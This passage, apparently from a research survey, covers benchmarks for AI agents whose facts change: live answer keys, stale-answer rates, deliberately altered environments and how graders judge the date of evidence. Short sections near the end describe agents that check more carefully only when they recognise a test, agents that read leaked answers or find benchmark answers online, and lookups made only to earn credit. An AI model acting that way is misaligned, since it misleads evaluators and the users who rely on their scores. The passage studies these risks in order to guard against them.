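2. It lists the values that a simple rule can extract from those records, such as the closing price in the latest row. Filters remove values that never change.
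3. A language model decides which values are worth asking about and writes the questions. It cannot change which row or field the program reads.
4. The software runs the program and rejects the question if a numerical result differs by more than 1% from the value the model stated. It also rejects any question that contains a calendar date.
5. It reuses the approved wording for other companies or funds by changing the names.

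This produced 3,320 questions. The team drew a test pool of 153 from those whose answers should change daily. About 110 of the 153 have an answer on any given day. The rest temporarily have none, for example when a company has had no trades of the relevant kind.

Once a day, the software changes the dates in each program, reruns it and saves the answers in a dated file that stays unchanged. The question is still about the closing price on the latest trading day, but the key now contains the new price. No person or language model takes part in the update. The team excludes prices that change by the minute, because two updates on the same day could produce different answers.

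Wang and colleagues give no cost figures. The data service is proprietary, so outsiders cannot freely rerun the programs, though the team can share the dated answers.

### How agents did on LiveSearch

The agents had ordinary web search instead of the professional data service. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored highest, at 76.7%, followed by Claude Opus 5 at 76.2%. GPT-6 Astra and Step 5 Preview both scored 74.5%, GLM-5.3 scored 73.3% and Kimi K3 scored 70.9%. The gap between first and last would be about six of the 110 questions, so the order is uncertain.

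Wang and colleagues compared three agents on 85 questions on September 14 and 16, 2026. The correct answers to 56 of the questions differed between the two dates. On September 16, DeepSeek V4 Pro got 42 of those 56 right, GLM-5.3 got 41 and Kimi K3 got 39. The paper does not report how often the agents returned an outdated answer, but even if every mistake had been the September 14 answer, the rates would have been only about 25% to 30%.

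The true rates are probably lower, because the team found other causes of error. Agents usually searched several times and compared two or three pages, but the figures on those pages were often defined differently from those in the key. For the yield on two-year Chinese government bonds, some agents gave a data website's figure of 1.247% instead of the official 1.2439%. Even with an up-to-date key, a current answer can therefore be marked wrong if it comes from a different source.

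These results do not show how often agents would choose to skip a lookup. In the runs on September 14 and 16, the instructions told agents to use evidence from their tools instead of memory. A model is also unlikely to have learned yesterday's share price in training.

LiveSearch is more informative about caches. Over three days, 76 of its 109 answers changed at least once. Wang and colleagues submitted the previous day's answers as if an agent had copied them, and 66 failed on one day and 68 on the next, so a cache that served day-old results would do badly on this benchmark. Answers from two days earlier failed on 71 questions, or 65%. If all the answers had changed at the same constant rate, about 85% would have failed after two days. Failures rose less than that because share prices changed almost daily while official interest rates barely moved.

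### Programs that read public websites

Most subjects have no professional data service. *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead gets its answers from programs that read public web pages at the moment of the test. One of its 320 questions asks whether Beijing's National Centre for the Performing Arts has any performances tomorrow. A similar program could read the museum's opening hours.

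Writing and maintaining one of these programs by hand took about four hours. When Claude 4.5 wrote them, human work fell to about three minutes per question, and each question used about 160,000 tokens. About 5% of the programs stopped working during the evaluation because websites had changed, and a repair agent fixed them all. It is harder to catch a program that still runs but reads the wrong part of a redesigned page.

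The eight models scored between 30.7% and 46.5%. About 20% of the failures came from agents that relied on search snippets without opening the page, so this answer key penalizes at least one way of saving money on lookups.

*Skill-based Agentic Evaluation for Real-time Data Science Tasks* (2026) also stores answers as programs and runs them on the same live data that the agent uses. It keeps the programs under version control, so reviewers can see every change to the definition of a correct answer.

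### Writing the test from the live web

DR-Arena, a system by Gao and colleagues, generates both the questions and the grading criteria at test time. It picks a topic from Google Trends, finds an informative web page and follows its links. Gemini 3 Pro then writes a question that draws on several of these pages, along with a checklist of facts and their sources. Two agents answer the question, and Gemini compares their answers against the checklist. If neither agent wins clearly, Gemini writes a follow-up question, which is usually harder.

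The resulting ranking of six agents had a correlation of 0.94 with Search Arena's, which is based on people's votes. But two experts who reviewed 64 rounds found that only 89.1% of the checklists were factually correct. The researchers also warn that Gemini, as the judge, may trust its own memory over the checklist and could penalize a current answer if its knowledge is outdated. DR-Arena does not record what the correct answers used to be, so it cannot measure a stale-answer rate.

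A current key can also reveal stale answers that the agent did not cause. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) tested whether AI search services reuse old copies of web pages. The researchers compared ordinary answers with control answers, for which they forced the service to download a new copy. With Anthropic's service, only the control answer matched the current page in 20 cases, and only the ordinary answer matched it in 3. The difference was not statistically significant for xAI (12 against 4), OpenAI (10 against 9) or Google (17 against 13). Only Anthropic's service included in its replies the time it had fetched each page. Without that information, an evaluator may blame an agent for skipping a lookup when the agent did look up the page but received an old copy.

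### Comparing scores from different dates

The main objection to live keys is that scores from March and October come from different tests. One reply is to archive every key, as LiveSearch does, so anyone can grade a saved answer against the key for the day the agent gave it. This makes the grading fair, but a new agent still cannot take the March test because the web has changed. Kasai and colleagues allow late entries only if the system uses nothing that became available after the original deadline. The rule matters because GPT-3's accuracy fell substantially when it searched more than about 24 hours after the questions came out.

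An answer key can also store the dates between which each answer was correct. The museum's entry would list 5 p.m. until June 30 and 6 p.m. from July 1, and the grader would use the answer for the date of the run. *CRAG* (2024), a set of questions for systems that search the web, similarly ties each answer to the time of the query. Date ranges also let the grader distinguish outdated answers from other wrong answers. Runs on different dates still aren't equally difficult, since a change may be harder to find a day after it happens than a year later.

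Overlapping question sets make agents easier to compare over short periods. LiveBench, a general benchmark described in *Position* (2026), replaces about a sixth of its questions each month, so researchers can compare agents from consecutive months on the other five-sixths. After six months, few or no questions remain in common. *RealClawBench* (2026), which uses tasks from real sessions with coding agents, proposes fixed releases for rankings and later versions to reflect changes in what users ask for.

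The fairest way to rank agents is to run them all in the same period. Zhou and colleagues tested eight models, and all eight scored higher on January 11, 2026 than on January 10, by an average of 3.8 points. An agent tested only on the 10th would therefore have been at a disadvantage against one tested only on the 11th. DeepSeek V3.2's score rose by 11.5 points, so even agents tested on the same day need repeated runs.

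Tracking one agent over time also requires repeated runs. In LiveSearch's comparison of 85 questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro got 57 right on each date, but 11 answers went from right to wrong and 11 from wrong to right. All three agents lost points on questions whose correct answers had not changed, so a lower score does not necessarily mean an agent missed a change.

HAL's evaluations cost about $40,000, so repeating all of them every quarter would cost about $160,000 a year at the same prices. An operator could save money by rerunning only the agents on or near the frontier.

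### Costs that change between runs

Costs on the live web also depend on the date, because search companies change their fees and pages get longer or shorter. The next table returns to Elm, the invented agent that makes 20 searches, and Fir, which makes 2 and reasons at length. Repeated text is billed at the cache price, and the search fee starts at $1 per thousand searches.

| | Elm | Fir |
|---|---|---|
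| Original run | 14.4¢ | 13.4¢ |
| Search fee doubles | 16.4¢ | 13.6¢ |
| Search results become twice as long | 20.6¢ | 13.8¢ |

Longer results raise Elm's bill by 43% and Fir's by only 3%, although neither agent has changed its behavior. If Elm ran in October and Fir in March, the leaderboard would exaggerate the cost of Elm's lookups. An operator can correct for a new fee by applying one price list to the recorded number of searches. Page length is harder to correct for, because the agent might have searched differently if the pages had been shorter.

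DR-Arena adds another difficulty because the number of rounds in a match depends on the opponent. GPT-5.1's search agent averaged fewer than two rounds against Grok 4's but 3.07 against o3's, so its cost per match would depend partly on which agents it faced.

Running every agent in the same period reduces differences in fees and page lengths, but search results can still change from day to day. To control them fully, an evaluator has to test agents on copies of websites and decide when those copies change.

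## Changing the environment between or during tasks

An evaluator can decide when the museum's closing time changes on a copy of its website, but not on the live web. WebArena, the benchmark built on copies of six websites, never changes them. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues showed how its leading agent, STeP, relied on the sites staying the same. STeP completed 35.8% of the tasks, over 10 percentage points more than the next agent. Some tasks required it to open a user's profile on a copy of Reddit. STeP's developers had programmed it to build the profile's address by adding "/user/" and the user's name to the site's base address.

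That shortcut fails as soon as the site changes its addresses, and an agent may need dozens of shortcuts per task. If each has a 1% chance of being outdated, a task that uses 30 of them will fail 26% of the time. STeP's developers wanted reusable routines for tasks they knew in advance, so fixed addresses made sense for them. But a buyer who wants an agent for real websites could easily misread the score.

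Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that change is hard to model. Designers would have to find real changes to published websites, build them into the test and keep them secret so developers could not prepare. Several benchmarks from 2026 now change their environments on purpose.

### One task in two copies

The basic method is to run the same task in two copies of an environment that differ in one fact. For example, a museum might close at 5 p.m. in one copy, matching the agent's notes, and at 6 p.m. in the other. The instructions, tools, notes and step limit are the same in both. An agent that gives the correct closing time in each copy has found the change, while one that answers 5 p.m. in both has missed it.

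The agent must be able to discover the change with a tool call, or a wrong answer would not be evidence about its willingness to check. The environment also must not announce the change, because the agent would then know when to check. In *AdaExploreBench* (2026), messages warn the agent that a sudden drop in its results may mean a rule has changed, and suggest more probing. This tests whether the agent can adapt, but not whether it checks unprompted.

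*ARE* (2025), a platform for building simulated environments, lets evaluators choose which events the agent is notified about. The settings range from only messages from its user to every event. An email that arrives without a notification is still in the inbox, so the agent can find it by looking. An evaluator could therefore run the same change with and without a notification.

Evaluators also need to confirm that the change happened as planned. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tests this before any agent runs. It checks that the change happens once, at the right moment, and affects only the intended record. It also checks that the task is still solvable and that the grader can tell right from wrong results. The team found 11 defects during development, seven of them after it had already scored agents with the faulty code.

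### Changes between tasks

In *When Memory Lies* (Sun and Zhang, 2026), an agent had to cross a frozen lake, drawn as an eight-by-eight grid, without stepping into a hole. It had one note per cell, such as "safe to walk", describing the lake before the researchers turned some ice into holes and some holes into ice. They left at least one route open. The agent's prompt included the whole current grid, so it could check a note without a tool call. The table shows GPT-4o's results when about 14% of the notes were out of date.

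| Notes in the prompt | Reached the goal | Fell into a hole |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 28.0% |
| All 64, including outdated ones | 14.4% | 74.4% |
| Only those that passed a check against the current grid | 32.8% | 31.6% |

GPT-4o's fatal runs with outdated notes lasted 8.5 steps on average, compared with 14.5 for its successful runs, so a cost column would make the failures look cheaper. Outdated notes had a much smaller effect on a newer model, Qwen3.6-Plus, which fell into a hole in 12% of runs with all the notes and 8% with none. These figures show the harm from trusting old notes, but they cannot be compared with results on an unchanged lake because every lake in the study changed.

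*Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied longer series of tasks. Its benchmark, ReScopeBench, has 352 tasks in 18 simulated applications, such as cinema booking and course registration. The agent does 16 to 32 tasks in each application and saves what it learns. The application changes without notice one to three times per series. For example, a delivery folder might move while the delivery rules stay the same. Each model also completed every series with its notes erased after each task.

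| Model | Score with notes erased | Score with notes kept | Notes kept, first task after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 25.9 | 81.1 | 50.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25.9 | 77.5 | 42.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.9 | 75.0 | 46.8 |

Keeping notes roughly tripled these models' scores, partly because the benchmark limits costly tool operations. Agents have enough budget to finish each task and look into a suspected change, but not to rediscover everything each time.

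The last column covers fewer tasks than the one before it, so part of the drop could come from those tasks being harder. Huang and colleagues also compared agents with and without notes on the same task, which removes that problem. When a change moved or renamed resources, the advantage of having notes shrank by 36 points but recovered almost fully by the fourth affected task. When a change altered which tools could complete an operation, the advantage shrank by 37 points and was still 9 points lower at the fourth task.

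Agents corrected their notes more slowly than they recovered their scores. No model had recorded more than 37.6% of the necessary updates after the first affected task. On average, agents made 12.7 rounds of tool calls on that task, up from 10.7 on the three before it. GPT-5.5 also made more rounds of calls but tried to edit its notes slightly less often. An agent can find the new folder, complete the task and leave the old location in its notes. A grader that checks only the completed task will miss this, and the agent may have to find the folder again.

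*TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) changes the design of websites but keeps the facts the same. It includes six versions of an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, in styles from the early web to the present, and 231 goals that apply to every version. Ishmam and Marino set aside some of the goals for training and tested agents on the rest. A failure means that the agent could not handle the design, not that it gave an outdated answer.

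The results support the concern about STeP. A small model, Qwen-3 4B, completed 22.0% of the tasks on the oldest version and 18.8% on the fifth. After training on recordings from the oldest version alone, it scored 23.0% on that version but only 9.7% on the fifth. Training on the first five versions raised its score on the unseen sixth version from 23.0% to 29.7%. Evaluators should therefore change a site's facts and its design in separate tests. If the museum's website changed its opening hours and its menu at the same time, a wrong answer could come from either old notes or poor navigation.

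### Changes between reading and acting

Even an agent that looks up a value can go wrong if the value changes before the agent uses it. Kadu and colleagues created this situation in a simulated clinic. After the agent reads where a session will take place and opens the booking form, the software moves the session to another location. The agent can only find the new location by reopening the original page. Claude Opus 5 attempted the same 16 bookings under three conditions.

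| Shown before the agent confirmed the booking | Correct bookings |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0 of 16 |
| A reminder to verify, with a link to the original page | 2 of 16 |
| The reminder, the link and the current location | 15 of 16 |

Given the reminder and link alone, the agent followed the link in only one run. Matching the bookings across conditions made a small test informative. Results differed between the last two conditions for 13 bookings, and in all 13 the agent did better when the location was shown. If the two conditions were equally good, the probability of all 13 differing in the same direction would be 0.0002.

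Kadu and colleagues ran a similar test in which the limit on an insurance policy changed before the agent approved a claim. Opus 5 reread the policy every time and got all 10 claims right without help. Claude Sonnet 5 got one right without help and nine when the software showed the current policy again, though this difference was no longer significant after correcting for the paper's 12 tests. Opus 5 may have checked the policy but not the clinic's location because the insurance instructions referred to the policy in force at approval, while the clinic instructions gave no similar hint.

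The location changed in all three clinic conditions, so the experiment measures the effect of showing information, not the effect of the change. The agent didn't disobey an instruction when it failed to recheck the location, and a careful person who had read it a minute earlier might have made the same mistake. Better software can sometimes replace a verification call, for example by showing the current location on the confirmation page.

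*When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) included an unchanged copy for comparison. In one example, a coding agent reads in a file that a shop offers free shipping on orders of at least $100. Someone then lowers the threshold in the file to $50. The old value remains in the agent's trace, so the agent wrongly says that a $60 order does not qualify.

Their benchmark, ConcordBench, uses 40 questions from HotpotQA with the source documents stored as files. The researchers inserted a false statement into a file, waited for the agent to read it, and then restored the original text. The correct answer was always the one in the restored file.

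| Model | File never altered | Altered, no notice | Altered, with a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 of 40 | 20 of 40 | 26 of 40 |
| GLM 5.2 | 40 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 23 of 40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 40 of 40 | 24 of 40 | 31 of 40 |

Every model answered all the questions correctly when the files were unaltered, so the errors in the other columns come from the intervention. The scores without a notice may be too high, because the restored text came from Wikipedia and a model could have known some answers from training.

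The notice said only that a file had changed. It helped GLM 5.2 mainly when the model reread the file. The model then answered 17 of 18 questions correctly, compared with 2 of 8 when it saw the notice while working but did not reread the file. Another version of the test did not accept an answer until the agent had viewed the exact changes. This raised GLM 5.2's score to 31 but used 663,000 tokens, three times as many as with unaltered files. The researchers' software, which repairs or removes outdated text in the trace, reached 40 of 40 with 390,000 tokens.

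### Plans that stop working

Some changes make the agent's whole plan impossible. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 227 tasks in which conditions change partway through. Ticket prices might shift while the agent is buying the cheapest flight, or a road might close along a delivery route. To make sure each change mattered, the team had one agent write a plan that ignored it and another run the plan, and kept the task only if the plan failed.

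The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 35.4% of the tasks. Hui and colleagues compared successful and failed traces and found three common mistakes:

- The agent kept following its old plan, often repeating a call that no longer worked.
- It noticed a problem but misunderstood the cause, for example by treating a new restriction as a typing error.
- It changed its plan and then stopped without checking that the new one had met the goal.

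The first two mistakes show that an agent can struggle to handle a change even when a tool returns an error. They also waste money on calls that cannot succeed. The researchers trained a small model on recorded runs, then trained it again after editing the recordings to remove blind retries and add checks after a failure and at the end. Its average fell from 32.7 to 15.3 calls per task while its score rose from 23.1% to 25.1%, so well-timed checks can lower the total cost.

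When Hui and colleagues removed the changes from the environment, all four models they retested scored higher, and their ranking changed substantially. The two versions were not perfectly matched, because the researchers had to rewrite the success criteria. Still, the new ranking suggests that a leaderboard based on an unchanging environment can lead people to pick the wrong agent for a changing one.

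### Scoring the pairs

Three more invented agents, Pine, Rowan and Spruce, each do 100 tasks in both copies of an environment. Pine never checks its notes, Rowan checks those that seem likely to be out of date, and Spruce checks them all. "Extra calls" are calls beyond those an agent would need if it trusted its notes.

| | Pine | Rowan | Spruce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, unchanged copy | 96% | 96% | 96% |
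| Accuracy, changed copy | 0% | 64% | 90% |
| Stale-answer rate, changed copy | 96% | 30% | 4% |
| Extra calls per task, unchanged copy | 0 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Extra calls per task, changed copy | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |

On the unchanged copy alone, Pine would rank first because it is the cheapest. The changed copy shows what the extra calls achieve and separates stale answers from other errors. Rowan gets 36 tasks wrong there, 30 because its answers are stale and six because of other mistakes, such as misreading the new page.

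Comparing each task's results across the two copies shows which failures the change caused. Rowan gets 62 tasks right in both copies, 34 only in the unchanged copy, two only in the changed copy and two in neither. The two tasks it fails in both copies were probably too hard for it anyway. If each copy had different tasks, an evaluator could not tell whether Rowan failed because a task was hard or because it missed the change.

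The unchanged copy also catches agents that discard knowledge too readily. *TEPA* (2026) includes this test in a single series of file-processing tasks. Partway through, the correct method changes for one file format and stays the same for another. An agent that deletes all its notes after the first unexpected result loses the ones that are still valid.

Evaluators need to count verification calls as well as stale answers, because an agent can eliminate stale answers by checking everything. *Risk-Aware Online Conformal State Probing* (2026) makes this point about a simpler decision-maker, which can bring its error measure to zero by observing the true state at every step.

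### How often the environment should change

If the evaluator combines the two copies into a single score, the winner depends on how many tasks include a change. With *q* as the share of changed tasks, an agent's overall accuracy is

accuracy = (1 − *q*) × accuracy in the unchanged copy + *q* × accuracy in the changed copy

The same weights apply to its calls. Suppose a correct answer is worth 20 cents and an extra call costs 1 cent. The next table shows the value per task of each agent's answers minus the cost of its extra calls.

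| Share of tasks with a change | Pine | Rowan | Spruce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | **19.0¢** | 18.6¢ | 16.2¢ |
| 10% | 17.3¢ | **18.0¢** | 16.1¢ |
| 50% | 9.6¢ | 15.0¢ | **15.6¢** |

Pine ranks first when fewer than about 4% of the tasks include a change, Rowan's selective checking ranks first between about 4% and 40%, and Spruce ranks first above about 40%. A benchmark designer could therefore put any of the three first by choosing what share of tasks include a change.

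No single share of tasks with a changing environment suits every use, because the risk that a check goes out of date depends on the setting. *Approved Too Late* (2026) examines simulated systems in which a guard approves or rejects proposed adjustments. The share of decisions that would be different eight simulation steps later ranged from 5.3% in one system to 48.4% in another. A step can represent a different length of time in each system, so these are not rates per minute.

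If a museum changes its hours once every two years on average, the chance that they change in the two minutes between an agent's lookup and its answer is about one in 500,000. At 2 cents per lookup, a second lookup would be worthwhile only if a mistake cost more than $10,000. If a ticket price changes every ten minutes on average, the chance is 18%, so a second check before paying is often sensible. In the main EnvOS and ConcordBench tests, the value always changed after the agent read it. These tests measure how well an agent copes with such a change, but an evaluator who relied on them alone to choose an agent would favor one that rechecks everything.

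A better approach is to publish the results for the two copies separately, as in the table for Pine, Rowan and Spruce. Readers can then apply their own *q*. This works if the agent starts each task afresh and cannot tell how common changes are. In a long series, the agent can learn from earlier tasks, so the rate of changes may affect its behavior. ReScopeBench has 26 changes in 352 tasks, or about one in 14, which leaves plenty of tasks where old notes are still useful.

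A limit on steps also discourages agents from checking everything. In *Ask the World Before Acting* (Song and Cai, 2026), each check used a step that the agent could have spent on its task. On tasks involving tools that depend on one another, agents that chose checks by their relevance to the task ended with 43.1% of their beliefs correct, versus 31.3% for agents that checked at regular intervals. When the researchers stopped using the agent's own uncertainty to choose checks, correct beliefs rose to 48.8%, but task success fell from 20.5% to 8.2%. Song and Cai attribute such trade-offs to checks that take steps away from the task, so a benchmark should score task success as well as the accuracy of the agent's beliefs.

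The share of facts that change matters even more if developers train agents in these environments. Phukan and colleagues propose training agents to decide what to verify, balancing accuracy against cost. An agent trained where half the facts change would learn to check too much for most uses, while one trained where almost nothing changes would learn to rely on its notes. Regular model updates would reduce the need for checks, and the developer would pay for each update once for all users, but only a check can catch a change that happened after the latest update.

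### Agents that recognize the test

An agent might learn to check its notes only when it seems to be in a test. Simulated companies, invented names and unusually frequent changes could all reveal the test. So could the timing, if a value always changes as soon as the agent opens a form. Such an agent would have a lower stale-answer rate on the benchmark than in use.

Including unchanged tasks and varying when changes happen both make the pattern harder to learn. EnvOS also has control tasks in which an unrelated record, such as the location of a different clinic session, changes at the usual moment. An agent that treats any activity as a sign that its answer is wrong would do badly on those tasks.

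Evaluators must also prevent the agent from seeing the answer. *A Verifier Can Leak the Answer* (2026) warns about benchmark tools that write the hidden answer into a field the agent can read and reward the agent for reading it. A label such as "hours changed" in a tool's output would have the same effect. Kadu and colleagues run the agent under a separate user account and test whether it can open the evaluator's files. Huang and colleagues search their task instructions and tools for leaked answers before testing any models.

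Despite these precautions, developers can still prepare for changes they have already seen, which is why Kapoor and colleagues wanted the changes kept secret. Evaluators can also compare how often an agent checks in the unchanged copy with how often it checks on similar requests from real users. If it opens the museum's page in 90% of the test tasks but only 20% of real requests, it probably gives users stale answers much more often than it does on the benchmark.

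## Grading the evidence an agent retrieved and its date

When a real user asks for the museum's closing time, there is usually no answer key and no altered copy of the website to compare against. But a grader, usually another language model, can still read the agent's trace and judge both whether the answer is right and whether it rests on current evidence.

An answer can pass one of these tests and fail the other. In *DataTrace*, Kwok, Lin and Luo (2026) measured how often this happens when agents diagnose faulty data pipelines. In their worked example, a dashboard reports revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million because the pipeline used the previous day's exchange rates. One agent inspects the exchange rates and the payments that depend on them, then blames the rates. Another reads only the dashboard and a log, and guesses the same cause. An evidence grade distinguishes the two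 agents because it requires an agent to have inspected at least half of a reference path from the fault to the symptom.

Seven commercial models named the right cause in 48% of runs on average, and about 18% of their correct answers lacked the required evidence. Some of those agents may have had other good evidence. In 7 of 64 tasks, an agent could follow one of the shortest routes to the fault and still cover less than half of the reference path.

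When a current answer passes the evidence check but doesn't match an old answer key, the operator has a reason to recheck the key. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked answers against evidence in this way in *FINEVERIFY* and found 10 errors among 200 BrowseComp-Plus questions. The errors included reference answers that the evidence did not support and questions with several valid answers.

### From a claim to a verdict

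Suppose an agent tells a visitor that the museum opened in 1923, closes at 6 p.m. on Thursdays and still has tickets for today's 3 p.m. tour. A grader can check the reply in four steps:

1. List the claims. This reply contains three.
2. Find the tool result that supports each claim. If there is none, the agent probably used a stored answer.
3. Read the date of that evidence.
4. Compare the evidence's age with how fast the fact changes.

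For the second step, Zhao and colleagues label each claim "supported", "not found" or "contradicted", then use the labels to choose among several answers to the same question. When they gave "not found" as much credit as "supported", GPT-5-mini's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus fell from 60.5% to 50.5%. A grader should therefore not treat missing evidence as support.

The fourth step can use the earlier formula for the chance that a fact has changed, 1 − e^(−λ*t*). If the grader tolerates a chance of at most ε, the oldest evidence it should accept has the age

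maximum age = −ln(1 − ε) / λ

The table uses a tolerance of 5%.

| Claim | Average time between changes | Oldest acceptable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The museum opened in 1923 | Never changes | No limit |
| It closes at 6 p.m. on Thursdays | 2 years | 37 days |
| Tickets are available for the 3 p.m. tour | 10 minutes | 31 seconds |

A page from last week is recent enough for the closing time but useless for the tickets.

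The rate of change is usually unknown, so a grader has to estimate it. *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* (2026) describes a search system that does something similar. A language model uses the top-ranked pages, their publication times and their authority to predict an expiry cutoff for each query. Each document then passes or fails a recency test.

*Navigating the Shift* (2026) uses a simpler score, 1 / (1 + age in days), for pages on every subject. That is reasonable for the paper's purpose of comparing the sources that AI search services and Google return, but it would be a poor way to grade an answer. A 30-day-old page with the museum's hours would score 0.03, although there is only a 4% chance that the hours have changed since then.

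### Four dates for one fact

A source can have a publication date, a last-edit date and a retrieval date, and the event it describes has a date too. Suppose a museum moved its closing time from 5 p.m. to 6 p.m. on July 1, 2026, and a visitor asks about it on December 1. A source could look current by one of its dates and still list 5 p.m.

| Date | Source | Time listed | Why the date misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
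| Publication | Travel article from September that copied an old guidebook | 5 p.m. | The article is newer than its information |
| Event | Notice of late opening from August 1, which ended in September | 8 p.m. | The notice describes the latest change to begin, but no longer applies |
| Last edit | Tourist office page with a new photo added in November | 5 p.m. | The editor did not update the hours |
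| Retrieval | Archived copy of the museum's page from May, fetched today | 5 p.m. | The fetch is new but the text is old |

The correct time is on the museum's own page, which dates from 2019 and shows no edit date. A grader that chose sources only by how new they are would reject that page. The most useful date would be the day someone last confirmed the hours, but few pages give it.

Graders often have less information about dates. *The Next Phase of Scientific Fact-Checking* (2025) notes that general evidence collections such as Wikipedia often lack dates for individual sentences. Some pages have no usable date. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) describes a model reviewer that rates each reference for timeliness, among other qualities. In its strictest mode, the reviewer gives lower ratings when the date is unclear, so it would rate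 the museum's page lower.

Language models can also confuse the dates they are given. In *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026) showed models two versions of a Wikipedia page, each with its revision date and the date someone had collected it. The correct answer was in the newer version. The researchers then swapped only the collection dates. Across five open models and 595 pages, accuracy was 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points lower when the older version had the collection date that matched the date in the question. On a separate set of 128 pages, accuracy still fell by 37.9 to 50.8 points when the researchers told the models not to choose by collection date. The effects on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were small. The study tested question answering rather than grading, but a cheap model could make the same mistake when grading evidence.

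Ahmed and colleagues found a way to reduce this kind of error. They gave models the same old document with two different current dates, one before the document became outdated and one after. The dates alone changed the answers only modestly. When the prompt stated when the document had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. A grading program should therefore work out the expiry date itself and give it to the model.

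### How well graders agree with people

*Mind2Web 2* (2025) grades answers that have no fixed answer key. Its 130 tasks include finding several pieces of furniture on IKEA's live website within a budget. Each task has its own grading program, which divides the answer into an average of 34 yes-or-no checks. A language model extracts each claim and its cited web address, then checks the claim against the page. If an essential check fails, that part of the answer scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the average of the remaining checks.

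A person repeated 720 of these checks and disagreed with the grader on 35. One of the graders' developers reviewed the disagreements and attributed 27 to errors by the person and 7 to errors by the grader. In the remaining case, the sources gave different years. The benchmark therefore reports that its graders were right 99% of the time. That figure may be slightly high, because the developer reviewed only disagreements and would have missed any errors that the person and the grader both made.

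The disagreement about the year shows a weakness in grading by citation. *Mind2Web 2* accepts a claim if at least one cited source supports it, so an agent could cite the September travel article for a 5 p.m. closing time and pass. *DREAM* (2026) criticizes earlier citation checkers for having no tools and not accounting for time. Its evaluator can search for evidence and penalizes outdated reports. In controlled experiments, its scores were much more sensitive to outdated content than those of existing benchmarks.

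Kapoor and colleagues, the researchers behind HAL, graded whole traces instead of citations. They used Docent, a tool that has a language model search traces for a described behavior. They refined simple questions into detailed decision rules and had GPT-5 apply the rules to 2,184 traces. People then reviewed samples of the traces it flagged. TAU-bench, in the last row, simulates airline customer service.

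| Benchmark | Behavior flagged | Flags reviewed | Flags confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | Breaking an instruction, such as answering without full evidence | 49 | 87% |
| CORE-Bench | Verifying a result | 31 | 100% |
| TAU-bench | Breaking an instruction | 36 | 94% |

These figures measure *precision*, the share of flags that are correct. The team did not measure how many cases the model missed, because that would have meant searching many long traces. If 200 answers lacked evidence and the model flagged 100 with 87% precision, it would find 87 of the 200 and miss 113.

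The AssistantBench rule for verification requires a second source but does not mention dates, so two outdated travel sites would satisfy it. The traces also contained eight cases where agents found the benchmark's answers online. A grader that checked only for a supporting page could accept a page containing those answers as evidence.

Agreement depends heavily on what the grader is judging. On the AssistantBench rule, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 had a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In *RubricAtlas* (2026), two model judges applied ten general rules about faulty facts, evidence and reasoning to research reports, and their median kappa was 0.16. *DeepTRACE* (2025), which audits citations in AI-written answers, reports a correlation of 0.72 between its model judge and people when rating confidence, but that figure doesn't cover source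 support.

A grader can recognize a stale answer more easily when given both the old and new answers. Ahmed and colleagues used a model to label replies as current, superseded or unclear. The model's labels matched the final human labels for 92.5% of 200 replies, although the two human labelers had initially agreed on only 76%.

Traces can also show that an agent chose an old document when a newer one was available. In *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?*, Galeone, Park and colleagues (2026) found a run in which the agent read a company's 2024 annual filing although the 2025 filing was in the same search results. Automated graders of traces are more reliable at identifying a fault than at locating it. Across 20 failed runs, the paper's automated analyzer named the same fault as independent model readers in 75 of 80 comparisons, but placed it within five steps of the reader's choice in only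 45.

### When a tool's message misleads the grader

A grader that works from the trace has only the text the tool returned. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, studied the consequences in a research assistant for the archive of the Pilsudski Institute in New York. The archive had 4,772 documents dated 1920, but the search tool returned at most 20, under a heading that began "Found 20 document(s)". An agent could conclude that only 20 existed, and a grader would find that the tool result supported the claim.

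Jeffries wrote 30 false answers based on three kinds of omission: limits on what the tool had searched, missing results, and estimates presented as exact values. Three models judged each answer twice, once with an incomplete tool message and once with a complete one. All 90 verdicts changed from acceptance to rejection when the message was complete. Labeling was much less effective for a fourth problem, in which agents confused document numbers with page-scan numbers, and acceptance of those false answers fell only from 18 to 14 out of 30.

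Another test used 46 false answers that agents had actually written after reading incomplete messages. The table shows how often models accepted them.

| Question to the grader | Tool message only | Tool message and missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

The graders caught every error only when they had the missing facts and had to judge correctness. Jeffries chose cases from known faults, so these percentages do not measure how common such errors are. The complete messages also contained instructions, such as a warning not to tell the user that a term was absent, so the added facts may not explain the whole effect.

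A search service that returns an old copy of the museum's page creates the same problem. The trace shows a lookup made today and a page that lists 5 p.m., so the grader may approve a stale answer if the service does not report when it fetched the page. The grader can check the live page, but that page may have changed since the agent's run, so operators also need to save the copy the agent read.

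### Lookups made for the record

If a leaderboard gives credit for recent evidence, a developer can earn it with lookups that the agent doesn't use. For example, the agent opens the museum's website, ignores the page and gives its stored answer. The trace then contains a recent source, but the answer is no better than it would have been without the lookup.

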